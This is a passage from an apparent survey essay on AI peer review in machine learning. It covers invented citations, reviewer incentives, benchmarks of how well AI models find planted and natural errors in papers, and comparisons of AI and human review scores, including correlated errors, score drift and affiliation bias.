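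GPTZero benefits when such findings alarm people. Its chief executive, Edward Tian, told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had since hired the company to check future submissions for fabricated citations. This conflict of interest is a reason to want an independent count, but it matters less than it would for a claim that AI wrote a paper, because anyone can look up a reference. The count also depends on whether it includes garbled entries for real articles.

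The 51 papers are about 1% of those checked, but this figure doesn't measure how often reviewers miss invented citations, because papers that reviewers rejected over their references never reached GPTZero's list of accepted papers. The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers* describes one that reviewers did catch, a study of brain activity called "BrainMIND" whose reference list included made-up titles and a co-author named "Jane Doe". One reviewer gave it a strong reject. The authors corrected the references, but withdrew the paper after further errors came to light. Some authors may also have added invented references after the reviews, when they prepared the final version of an accepted paper.

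The NeurIPS figure shows that reviewers do not routinely look up references. They could, but at a few minutes each, fifty references would take hours. An invented citation also does not mean that a paper's results are wrong.

Errors in the argument matter more, and they seem to be far more common. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker based on GPT-5 that looked for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers, all of which had passed human review at ICLR, NeurIPS or the journal TMLR. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, more than half of them mathematical. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 83.2%, which suggests nearly four real mistakes per paper. This average counts a wrong constant that changes nothing the same as an error that invalidates the main result.

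### What a reviewer gains by checking

Conferences give reviewers little reason to check carefully. The work is mostly unpaid, and a growing part of it is compulsory. ICML requires qualified authors to review if they want their own submissions considered, which is why it could punish reviewers by rejecting their papers. One respondent to the survey by Kim and colleagues wanted reviewing to feel rewarding instead of "like an unpaid tax on doing research". If checking the proof in one paper takes a day, checking five takes a working week.

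Requiring people to review may not be the problem by itself, however. Goldberg and colleagues cite an analysis of NeurIPS 2020 in which area chairs rated invited reviewers no higher than reviewers drawn from the submitting authors, and rated less experienced reviewers slightly higher than experienced ones. As with ICML 2020, these ratings reflect how good the reviews seemed.

The lack of feedback on accuracy is probably a bigger obstacle. Reviewers hear from the authors within weeks if they wrongly claim to have found an error, but usually hear nothing if they overlook a real one. If someone exposes the error two years later, nobody tells the anonymous reviewers, so they can't learn from having missed it. An area chair also can't easily reward a reviewer who spent a day on the proof over one who wrote a fluent page about its significance.

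Prizes can make this worse if they depend on how a review looks. ICML 2026 gave its top reviewers free registration, and conferences generally choose such winners by asking area chairs to rate the reviews. Given Goldberg and colleagues' results, a reviewer competing for a prize might do better to spend an hour lengthening the review than checking the proof. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes that authors rate reviews as well, and that conferences release the reviews in stages so that authors cannot use their ratings to retaliate. This could discourage vague criticism, but it would do little to encourage reviewers to look for errors, since authors would be rating the people who found fault with their work.

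Publishing reviews is another option. Rao, Payan and colleagues surveyed 2,385 people for *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), and about half of the respondents said they felt more motivated to write a good review when it might become public. The researchers also used AI to annotate 4,244 reviews. They found that reviews from ICLR 2023, which publishes all its reviews, were about 6.5% more correct than those from NeurIPS 2022, which by default publishes only the reviews of accepted papers. The two conferences differ in other ways, so openness may not be the cause.

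### Were reviewers ever meant to audit?

Some would reply that reviewers judge a paper's contribution and were never meant to audit it. Conference rules partly support this view, since ICML lets reviewers skip the appendices and admit that they did not check the maths. Nobody could expect a volunteer to audit five papers in four weeks. The reply is a good defence of reviewers who miss invented citations, which software can look for more easily than a specialist can.

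This reply works less well for the planted flaws, which were in the main text and concerned key contributions. A false result contributes much less than a true one, and ICML also asks reviewers to score soundness. The reply could excuse the 54 reviewers who said nothing about the flawed part, but not the 19 who believed it was sound, since they gave an opinion on its correctness apparently without checking it. NeurIPS also puts correctness first when it learns of a serious error. In the 2021 experiment, its chairs rejected four papers for a fatal flaw, including one that one of the committees had selected as a spotlight.

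If reviewers don't audit papers, then nobody audits most of them. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that preventing flawed publications is probably impractical, given reviewers' incentives, so conferences should make it easier to correct errors after publication. Its examples include a paper whose theory was empty because its proof assumed something stronger than the conclusion. The 2025 paper acknowledges that some of its evidence is informal.

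If reviewers mainly judge a paper's contribution, as the reply suggests, acceptance is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. Human reviewers may also find so few errors that an AI reviewer could catch several times as many and still miss most of them.

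## Tests of AI reviewers on papers with known errors

Liu and Shah ran an early test of AI error-checking in May 2023, with the 13 short papers mentioned earlier. They wrote the papers themselves, put one error in each, and collected nine GPT-4 responses per paper, three to each of three prompts. GPT-4 found 7 of the 13 errors, if an error counts as found when any of the nine responses caught it. The six papers whose errors it missed did not include full proofs, so it had no faulty step to find and would have had to know from elsewhere that the claim was false. It also raised false alarms on two papers. The eight other models Liu and Shah tried found no errors.

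In a pilot by Liu and Shah, GPT-4 gave much more useful answers when asked a specific question, such as whether a paper contained errors, than when asked to write a review. A reviewer who simply asks for a review may therefore not get the model's best error-checking.

### Where the answer key comes from

Most later researchers have inserted errors into real papers, usually by having an LLM rewrite a passage. They know what they changed, and they can easily produce hundreds of test cases. But the errors an LLM writes may not resemble the mistakes scientists make, and the edit can leave traces. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people read 50 of their insertions. The readers judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the surrounding text and that 8% sounded obviously AI-written. An AI reviewer might notice the incoherence or the AI-sounding prose instead of the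 error.

Papers that authors have retracted or corrected contain natural mistakes. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 such papers containing 91 errors that the original authors had acknowledged. Because someone had already noticed these errors, the hardest ones to find are probably missing. Retraction notices can also be too vague to grade against. Teo and colleagues describe one that mentions only a flaw in Lemma 9. An AI review had said that the paper did not convincingly establish the lemma, but the LLM grader did not accept this as an exact match. An AI system with web search might also find the notice online.

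Experts can also mark the errors in a text themselves, or judge the errors that an AI system reports, as they did for the GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human*. This works for natural errors that nobody has announced. But expert time is expensive, and experts miss errors too. If they check only the errors the AI reported, they won't find the ones it missed.

### Recall, precision and localisation

Recall is the share of known errors that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its complaints that are right. Suppose 50 papers contain one error each. A tool makes 400 complaints, and 40 of them correctly identify an error. Its recall is 40/50, or 80%, but its precision is 40/400, or 10%. If a person needs ten minutes to check each complaint, checking them all takes about 67 hours, or 100 minutes for every real error. A second tool that makes 25 complaints and gets 20 right has a recall of 40%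 and a precision of 80%. Checking its complaints takes 12.5 minutes per real error, so a reviewer with only an afternoon would find more errors with the second tool.

Localisation means pointing to the right place. If only 30 of the first tool's 40 correct complaints pointed to the right place, the tool would have located 60% of the errors. The SPOT benchmark counts an error as found only if the model gives both the right location and a matching description. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts a highlighted passage that overlaps the faulty text, so a model could get credit for highlighting the right sentence for the wrong reason.

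Precision is difficult to measure because real papers contain errors that nobody planted or announced. Son and colleagues counted every complaint that did not match their list of known errors as false. By that standard, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, had a precision of 6.1%, or about sixteen complaints for each match. They thought the models were highly unlikely to be finding real errors outside the list. *To Err Is Human* reports many mistakes in published papers, which gives some reason to doubt this, so 6.1% is probably too low. Many other benchmarks report only recall, so a system can score well on them by complaining about everything.

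### Tests with inserted errors

Xi and colleagues built a test designed to be difficult, using papers accepted at ICML 2025. An LLM listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages to undermine one of them. The researchers then discarded every error that a fresh copy of the same LLM found. This left 713 altered papers, 448 by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 265 by GPT-5. Five models could each highlight up to ten passages per paper, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, highlighting a correct passage for 39.1% of the errors, but its first choice was right only 9.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 21.5% of the errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro 19.8%.

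Because of the filter, these figures don't show how often the models find errors in general. During filtering, GPT-5 looked for 1,358 errors it had created and found 726 of them (53%). It had some help because it knew from the prompt that someone had broken a claim, but an earlier filter had already removed thousands of errors as too easy.

Biswas and colleagues built a broader test for the AAAI-26 review system. They had GPT-5.4 make 783 alterations to 120 papers from the previous year's conference, then compared the system's reviews with those from a single prompt. The system ran on GPT-5 and examined each aspect of a paper in a separate stage before drafting, criticising and revising a review.

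| Aspect altered | Found with a single prompt | Found by the AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story (the problem, the contribution and the case for it) | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The significance stage found 53% of those alterations, but only 45% appeared in the final review. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a similar loss in another staged system, which recorded some errors in its log but left them out of its review.

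Two people independently checked 35 of the AAAI-26 alterations, and only 22 were accepted by both as errors that a review should mention. Those 22 included 6 of the 7 correctness alterations, but only 3 of the 7 for presentation and 3 of the 7 for significance. A system may have been right to ignore some of the alterations, so the overall 64% is hard to interpret, though the correctness figures are more trustworthy.

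Teo and colleagues mapped the claims and evidence in 257 papers as networks, then inserted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim to vary their importance. Their review system, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, goes through each paper three times, first outlining it, then taking detailed and critical notes, and finally writing the review. With four reviews per paper, at least one caught more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of the next-best system. The competing systems ran on GPT models, but when the researchers switched one of them to the same Claude model, it improved considerably and still finished well behind, so both the model and the design helped.

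Alharbi (2026) reported the lowest detection rates in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, after inserting 145 errors into 55 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Each paper kept the evidence contradicting the error, so a reader could detect it. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for a review and 22.2% when also told to cross-check numbers and figures. Neither noticed any reversed trends under the ordinary prompt. Showing the models the figures made them miss more errors and give higher scores, and half of the reviews written without figures described figures anyway. On the unaltered papers, the models' average scores were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group of submissions, including clear rejections that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

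Alharbi tested two open-weight models from around the end of 2024 and concludes that current LLMs are unsuitable as scorers, screeners or figure checkers. Results from those two models can't support such a general conclusion in August 2026.

### Mistakes that the authors admitted

In spring 2025, o3 had a recall of 21.1% on the natural errors across all of SPOT. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher recall on 29 of SPOT's equation and proof errors, from 26 papers in maths and computer science. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), and the Paper Assistant Tool, running on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). The tool divides a paper into segments, checks each in depth, with more computation for the difficult ones, and merges the reports. In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call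 accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

Jayaram and colleagues list 21.1% as the previous best, but that figure covers all of SPOT, which includes many duplicated images, and comes from a stricter grader. On equation and proof errors alone, o3 had already found 62.6% when given four attempts. One call to the newer model is therefore not obviously better than four calls to the older one. The gain from 16 errors found to 26 with the same model is the clearer advance.

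With 29 errors, the tool's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 96%. The tool's developers ran the test themselves and did not report the tool's precision. The tool's last stage uses Google search, so it may have found information about the errors online. Teo and colleagues turned off web search in their test on withdrawn papers so that the system couldn't find the retraction comments.

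### Clean copies and missing text

The best evidence on false alarms comes from Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026). *Auditing AI peer reviewers* tested twelve systems on 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints. Each system reviewed an untouched copy of every paper and copies with inserted errors, 357 errors in total, which ranged from subtle to blatant. GPT-5.5 with a long, detailed prompt found 61% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, runs code to check numbers, uses computer algebra for the maths, and reads the papers cited. It found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 77% in machine learning.

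Most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and maths complaints were the main source of false positives. Zubeldia and colleagues had LLMs and software check the complaints about the untouched copies, so complaints about real errors that nobody had planted did not count as false positives. This explains part of the contrast with SPOT's 6.1% precision. But they checked only definite claims of error, not tentative ones, which also take up a reader's time. They also used Skepthical's own maths module to judge the maths complaints, which may have favoured Skepthical.

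Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models too easily found the errors in the first version, which were mostly inserted mistakes, so Litvak also deleted information, such as a sentence explaining how the authors had calculated their main measure. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors, at about 30 cents a paper. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions. One was a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, which readers need to judge whether the authors picked their results selectively.

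Running the same model three times did not turn up more errors, but adding different models did, so the models' mistakes are evidently not perfectly correlated. But pooling makes more work for the reader. The eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard produced 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. Litvak did not check how many were correct.

### Why the results disagree

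The detection rates range from 12% to 90%, and the age of the model is only one reason:

| Test | Main model | Model released | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Shah | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 54%, best of nine responses |
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral Large | Late 2024 to early 2025 | 12%, or 22% when told to cross-check |
| Son and colleagues | o3 | April 2025 | 21% |
| Teo and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | Over 70% in main claims |
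| Xi and colleagues | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39% |
| Biswas and colleagues | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 64% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early 2026 | 90% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Early to spring 2026 | Up to 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning |

Even the newest of these models are over six months old, and their developers have since replaced them. The AI systems available in December 2026 would probably score higher.

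Models of the same age can also differ widely in how many errors they find. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report in one sentence, GPT-5.5 found 60% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. Two small open-weight models trained specifically to review papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. Gemini's score rose from 12% to 37% and Claude's from 37% to 53%, while GPT-5.5's barely changed. Tools help when they supply something the model lacks. Letting Claude run code and look things up raised its detection of maths errors from 55% to 71% and of numerical errors from 79% to 91%. Splitting the work into steps seems to help most with errors that span several parts of a paper. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, found that a system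 that keeps a running summary caught 10 to 18 percentage points more of the errors in claims, reasoning and experiments than a single prompt did. The gain was under two points for small changes to formulas.

The choice of errors matters at least as much. The AAAI-26 system and the best entry in FLAWS both used GPT-5, which found 39% of the errors in FLAWS but 61% of the AAAI-26 correctness errors, even with a single prompt. Much of this difference probably comes from the FLAWS filter.

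It is less clear whether natural errors are harder to find than inserted ones. Teo and colleagues' system found over 70% of the contradictions inserted into main claims, but only 16% of the errors in withdrawn papers under strict matching and 26% under looser matching. They suggest that this is because inserted errors are easier to find and because their system was not designed for the maths and physics papers that make up most of the withdrawn set. The system also analyses at most ten pages of main text in depth, so it may not have checked some of the faulty lemmas closely. The Paper Assistant Tool scored 90% on natural errors with a newer model and much more computation, which suggests that these obstacles can be overcome, at least in maths.

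### Knowing that something is wrong and knowing what

Error sets are also useful for research on scalable oversight more generally. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most experiments on oversight methods such as debate (in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge) measure only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. A judge may reject a flawed answer by objecting to a part that was correct, and a method that succeeds in this way may fail on harder problems.

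To test for this, the researchers assembled five collections of long worked answers, covering medicine, maths, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed the correct answers and recorded what was wrong with most of the flawed ones. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o distinguished flawed answers from correct ones about as well as Claude Opus 4, but was worse at identifying the flaw. The best model identified it in 69% of the flawed answers.

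Models had the most trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict on a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the faulty reasoning in 40% of these, compared with 26% for human experts, although the experts often disagreed about what the fault was. The equivalent in peer review is a true theorem with a broken proof. Teo and colleagues' benchmark doesn't cover this case, because its errors are statements changed to contradict the rest of the paper.

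Recchia and colleagues also found large differences between models on the same task, which makes sandwiching experiments possible without a human judge. A weak model can supervise a stronger one, with the experts' notes as the answer key. Papers with planted errors could be used for similar experiments with human reviewers as the supervisors. FLAWS and the AAAI-26 benchmark measure only what the AI reports, not whether a reviewer reading the report would accept the real errors and dismiss the false ones.

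### Confirming an error report

Confirming an error is usually much quicker than finding it, as with the proof step in the earlier learning-rate example. In the Banach space paper, a specialist with the counterexample only needs to check that it meets the theorem's conditions and breaks its conclusion. FLAWS relies on the same idea, with a human reviewer checking the passages that the AI highlights. Xi and colleagues used the number of passages as a proxy for the reviewer's effort and did not time anyone, so how much time this saves is unknown.

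False alarms reduce that saving. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that lists ten possible problems per run and has a 10% chance of including a critical error. Ten runs produce about 100 complaints to check for one expected critical error, and there is still a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the runs found one. Dismissing a false claim that a proof is wrong can also take as long as confirming a true one, because the reader has to understand the step either way.

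AI can help identify factual errors in review comments, but only modestly so far. *PremiseCheck* (2026) presents a system for this task. In its set of reviews of language-technology papers, 4.8% of comments contained a factual error. Errors were two to three times as common among the 5% of comments that the system rated most suspicious, so most of its flags were still false alarms.

When an AI reviewer finds no errors, a person has nothing to check. Suppose one paper in five has a fatal error, and a tool finds 70% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in a paper, the chance that the paper has a fatal error falls from 20% to 0.06/0.86, or 7%. If the tool finds only 20% of fatal errors, the chance falls to 17%. The two empty reports look identical, so the reviewer can interpret them only by knowing the tool's recall on papers like this one. Recall measured on inserted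 errors may be a poor guide to that. In practice, the report will rarely be empty. An AI review may list a dozen small complaints and not mention the main proof, and a reviewer could easily take this as a sign that the proof is sound.

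## Comparisons of AI and human scores

Planting errors in papers can show whether an AI reviewer finds a particular mistake, but not whether it recognises a good paper. To test how well AI reviewers judge overall merit, researchers mostly compare their reviews with human ones, because human scores are the only measure of merit that nearly every conference paper has.

### Overlap in the points raised

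The first large comparison covered comments, not scores. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 comment on 3,096 papers from Nature-family journals and 1,709 ICLR submissions, then matched its points with those in the human reviews. On average, a given human reviewer's report contained 30.9% of GPT-4's points on the Nature papers and 39.2% on the ICLR submissions. The overlap between two human reviewers was similar (28.6% and 35.3%). When the researchers shuffled GPT-4's comments between similar papers, the overlap fell to 0.4% for Nature and 3.9% for ICLR, so GPT-4 wasn't just making remarks that fit any paper.

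GPT-4 was more likely to make a criticism that several human reviewers also made. It raised 15% of the points raised by only one ICLR reviewer and 39% of those raised by three or more. It was also about eleven times less likely than humans to comment on novelty. A model's reviews can therefore overlap with human reviews as much as human reviews overlap with each other and still neglect novelty, which conferences ask about.

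These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a match, so it makes sense to compare them only within a study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of Nature-family papers with 45 expert scientists, counted a match only when two reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. By that standard, two humans overlapped 3.4% of the time and two AI reviewers 20.9%. AI reviewers overlapped much less with humans than with each other, so replacing one human on a panel with one AI reviewer barely reduced the variety of criticisms.

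### One model against one reviewer

In the fullest comparison of scores, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (December 2026), Wei, Mueller and colleagues tested eight LLMs from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They compared the models with recorded human judgments at four stages: the independent reviews, the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision. Individual LLMs' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' scores did, with Kimi K3's agreeing most closely.

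Some of that agreement could come from memory, because the decisions on many of these papers have been public for years. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 decided ICLR 2026 papers. The model named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. An earlier version, Opus 4.6, accepted all 11 decided papers it said it recognised, compared with about five expected acceptances.

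Guo avoided the problem by testing twenty models on ICLR 2027 submissions after the first human reviews but before any decisions. Guo set aside one human reviewer per paper, then measured how well those reviewers' ratings and each model's rankings correlated with the other two reviewers' average rating.

| Model | Papers | Model's correlation with two reviewers | Third reviewer's correlation with them |
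|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 119 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The samples are small, and the 95% intervals for all three differences just include zero. The models probably do better than a third reviewer and are very unlikely to do much worse.

A third reviewer is a weak benchmark, though. Across all 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews, one reviewer's rating correlated with the average of the other two at only 0.20. This correlation would be about 0.37 if ICLR reviewers were as consistent as those at NeurIPS 2021, where two single reviewers' ratings correlated at about 0.3. ICLR's four-point scale probably explains part of the gap, since more than half of all ratings were a 2.

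This makes the correlation of 0.15 that Baumann and colleagues found between AI and human scores seem less damning. They also tested which scores better predicted decisions at ICLR 2026, using 8,015 papers that had at least one AI-written review and one human review. When a random accepted paper was compared with a random rejected one, the accepted paper had the higher average human score 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time.

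The comparison somewhat favours the humans. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and about a fifth of all reviews were AI-written, so the human average probably covered more reviews per paper and was less noisy. A classifier labelled the reviews from their text alone, so some reviews labelled as AI-written may have scores chosen by people who had an LLM write the text. If so, the 71% partly measures those people's judgment.

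### Why eight models are worth fewer than three reviewers

Even if one LLM is about as good as one human reviewer, eight LLMs may not be as good as eight humans. Wei and colleagues found that eight LLMs together agreed with human ratings only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'.

A simple formula illustrates how this can happen, although it is not the method Wei and colleagues used. By the variance formula given earlier, n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r are worth

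n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. If r is 0.3, eight judges are worth 2.6 independent ones and sixteen are worth 2.9. No number of judges is worth more than 3.3.

Human reviewers make correlated errors too. Suppose one LLM is as accurate as one human, human errors correlate at 0.1, and LLM errors correlate at 0.4. The average of eight LLMs is then as accurate as the average of 2.4 humans. If LLM errors correlate at 0.3, it is as accurate as the average of 3.1 humans. These correlations are invented, but they show that a result like the one Wei and colleagues report can arise when LLM errors are three or four times as correlated as human errors.

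LLM judges also make correlated errors on tasks with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine LLM judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

Choosing models from different companies for a panel may not do much to reduce their shared errors. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different providers. Better models might therefore make a panel more accurate without making it more independent.

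Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that when the models in Wei and colleagues' study read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings. Nine AI systems then acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of this difference is expected, because the human reviews had helped the conference reach its decision.

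Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Even with their reviews pooled, the eight models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. A second human committee may miss more. In Liu and colleagues' reanalysis of NeurIPS 2021, the second committee failed to raise 66% of a reviewer's points. The models aren't necessarily better at finding weaknesses, because the two studies matched points differently and eight LLMs probably list many more problems than a committee does. But a panel of LLMs seems more useful for collecting possible problems than for scoring papers, provided someone has time to go through the list.

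### Similar reviews from AI, and increasingly from people

The text of AI reviews suggests that the models' scores correlate because the models read papers similarly, not because different readings happen to lead to the same verdict. Baumann and colleagues generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR 2026 papers and measured how similar the reviews of each paper were, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The average similarity was 0.882 for AI reviews and 0.811 for human reviews. The AI reviewers also reused stock questions. "How does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrase in human reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of the papers.

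The effect is much smaller in reviews that people submitted. Between reviews of different ICLR 2026 papers, the average similarity was 0.486 for fully AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest. The effect may be smaller because reviewers used different models and prompts, or edited the results. This type of measure also mixes wording with content, so two reviews can look similar because they share a style.

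Scores also vary with the design of the AI system. *ScholarPeer* (2026) reports a diversity score of 0.01 to 0.02 for models fine-tuned to write reviews, 0.31 for its own system of several cooperating agents, and 0.43 for human committees.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) uses an LLM to split each review into the separate problems it raises and match those across reviews, so that differences in style don't affect the comparison. It defines the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. For reviews of the same ICLR paper, average overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers listed about as many problems in both years, but the number of new problems added by a third review fell from 6.1 to 5.5.

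LLM use probably explains part of the rise. In 2026 and 2027, pairs of reviews that a detector flagged as LLM-written or LLM-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than unflagged pairs for the same paper. Shared style doesn't seem to explain the gap, because having an LLM rewrite human reviews raised the measured overlap by less than one point. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, which may be because the detector missed some LLM use or because something else changed.

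If reviewers increasingly rely on LLMs, human scores become a worse standard for evaluating AI. Guo's human ratings came from the same ICLR 2027 reviews in which Gusev found this overlap, so some of the apparent agreement between models and people may be agreement between models. This problem should affect the older papers in Wei and colleagues' sample less, but models are more likely to remember those papers from training.

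Recent reviews could also be risky as training data because some may be AI-written. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that, in experiments with one family of models, training on AI-written reviews made a model's ratings bunch together and its reviews more alike.

### The same paper scored again

A University of Auckland team led by Zongrui Yang tested whether models give a paper the same score each time. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that the team collected nearly 14,000 AI reviews of 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026, with each model reviewing each paper ten times. The steadiest model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

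Voss's headline gets this backwards, since 56.5% is the share of papers that received the same score in all ten runs. That is a strict test, because if each run had a 94% chance of producing a paper's usual score, only about 54% of papers would get the same score all ten times. Depending on the model, the scores for 91.5% to 100% of papers stayed within one point across all ten runs, while human reviewers of the same paper differ far more.

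Running the same model again is more like having one reviewer reread a paper than like adding a second reviewer, because a model that gets a method wrong in one run may well repeat the error in the others.

Switching to a newer version of a model can change the scores far more than rerunning the same version. On a sample of about two dozen ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of papers on the accept side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, rated 12% on that side, and human reviewers rated 31% there. On 183 randomly chosen submissions, the share fell by 52 percentage points between the two versions. Telling both models that the conference accepts about 30% of papers did not bring their ratings closer to the human reviewers'. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, and Opus 4.6 rose to 92%.

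Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57. They differed mostly in how harsh they were. Guo removed the scores from the critiques, had each version rate the other's, and found that much of the change came from the critiques themselves. Even after an LLM stripped out the evaluative wording, Opus 5.5's critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another LLM judged that the papers supported a similar share of each model's listed weaknesses (83% and 87%). The newer model may read more thoroughly, and its long list of faults may make any paper look bad.

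The models also used very little of the scale. The twenty models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while humans did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of the 20 award-winning papers it did not recognise.

Whether an LLM reviewer is too lenient or too harsh depends mostly on the model. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers gave average scores of 7.3 (GPT) and 6.1 (Claude), compared with 4.3 from humans. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four LLMs on 200 articles already published in leading journals. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of them, and another did so for all of them. A conference that filtered papers by AI score would have to recheck its cut-off for every new version of the model. Filtering by relative ranking would be safer, though rankings also change somewhat between versions.

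### Affiliation and other shared preferences

LLMs may also share preferences unrelated to a paper's content. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs 252 ICLR 2025 papers and changed only the author's details. Each paper appeared under eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, with male and female names.

Most ratings did not change with the author's affiliation, but those that did usually favoured the highly ranked university. For accepted papers, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite rated the highly ranked university higher in 25.2% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one higher in 7.4%. The rest were ties. Llama 3.1 70B gave tied ratings 97.2% of the time. One Gemini review included the comment that an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Models also favoured senior researchers over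 undergraduates, and authors with 100 publications at top venues over those with none. Results for gender were mixed.

For seven of the models, the researchers also calculated an average rating from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible score. This produced far fewer ties, and Ministral 8B favoured the highly ranked university in 68.6% of comparisons and the lower-ranked one in 26.6%. This is good evidence that the bias is consistent, but not that it is large, because even a difference of a hundredth of a point counts as a preference.

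The practical risk at machine learning conferences is smaller than these results suggest, because the main conferences hide authors' names from reviewers. The nine models are also old, and several are small. Alharbi tested two other older models and found that author identity had minimal effect. However, hiding names may not work if a model recognises the paper, as Opus 5.5 did with some ICLR 2026 titles. A model should not recognise a new submission, but a rejected paper may have been online for a year by the time its authors resubmit it.

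LLMs may also share a preference for AI-written text. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports that LLM reviewers based on several different models scored LLM-written papers above human-written ones. Human judges who compared the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the LLM-written one in 33.3%. These pairs are not a representative sample, but the human judges clearly did not share the models' strong preference.

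### What agreement can establish

Suppose a committee accepts 25 of 100 papers without noticing that five of the 25 have fatal errors. One AI system has learned the committee's habits and makes the same decision on 95 papers. Another makes the decisions the committee would have made if it had known about the errors. It rejects the five flawed papers and accepts the next five on the list, so it agrees with the committee on 90 papers. Ranking the systems by agreement alone would put the first ahead, although the second makes better decisions.

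The same problem affects the results on correlated errors. Wei and colleagues measured the models against recorded human judgments, so if all eight models noticed a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, their low scores would count as eight matching errors. The study's main measure of missed weaknesses also gives no credit for problems that only the AI raised. King and Worthington (2026) argue in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews are now better than strong human ones. If they are right, some of the errors the models appear to share are probably correct judgments.

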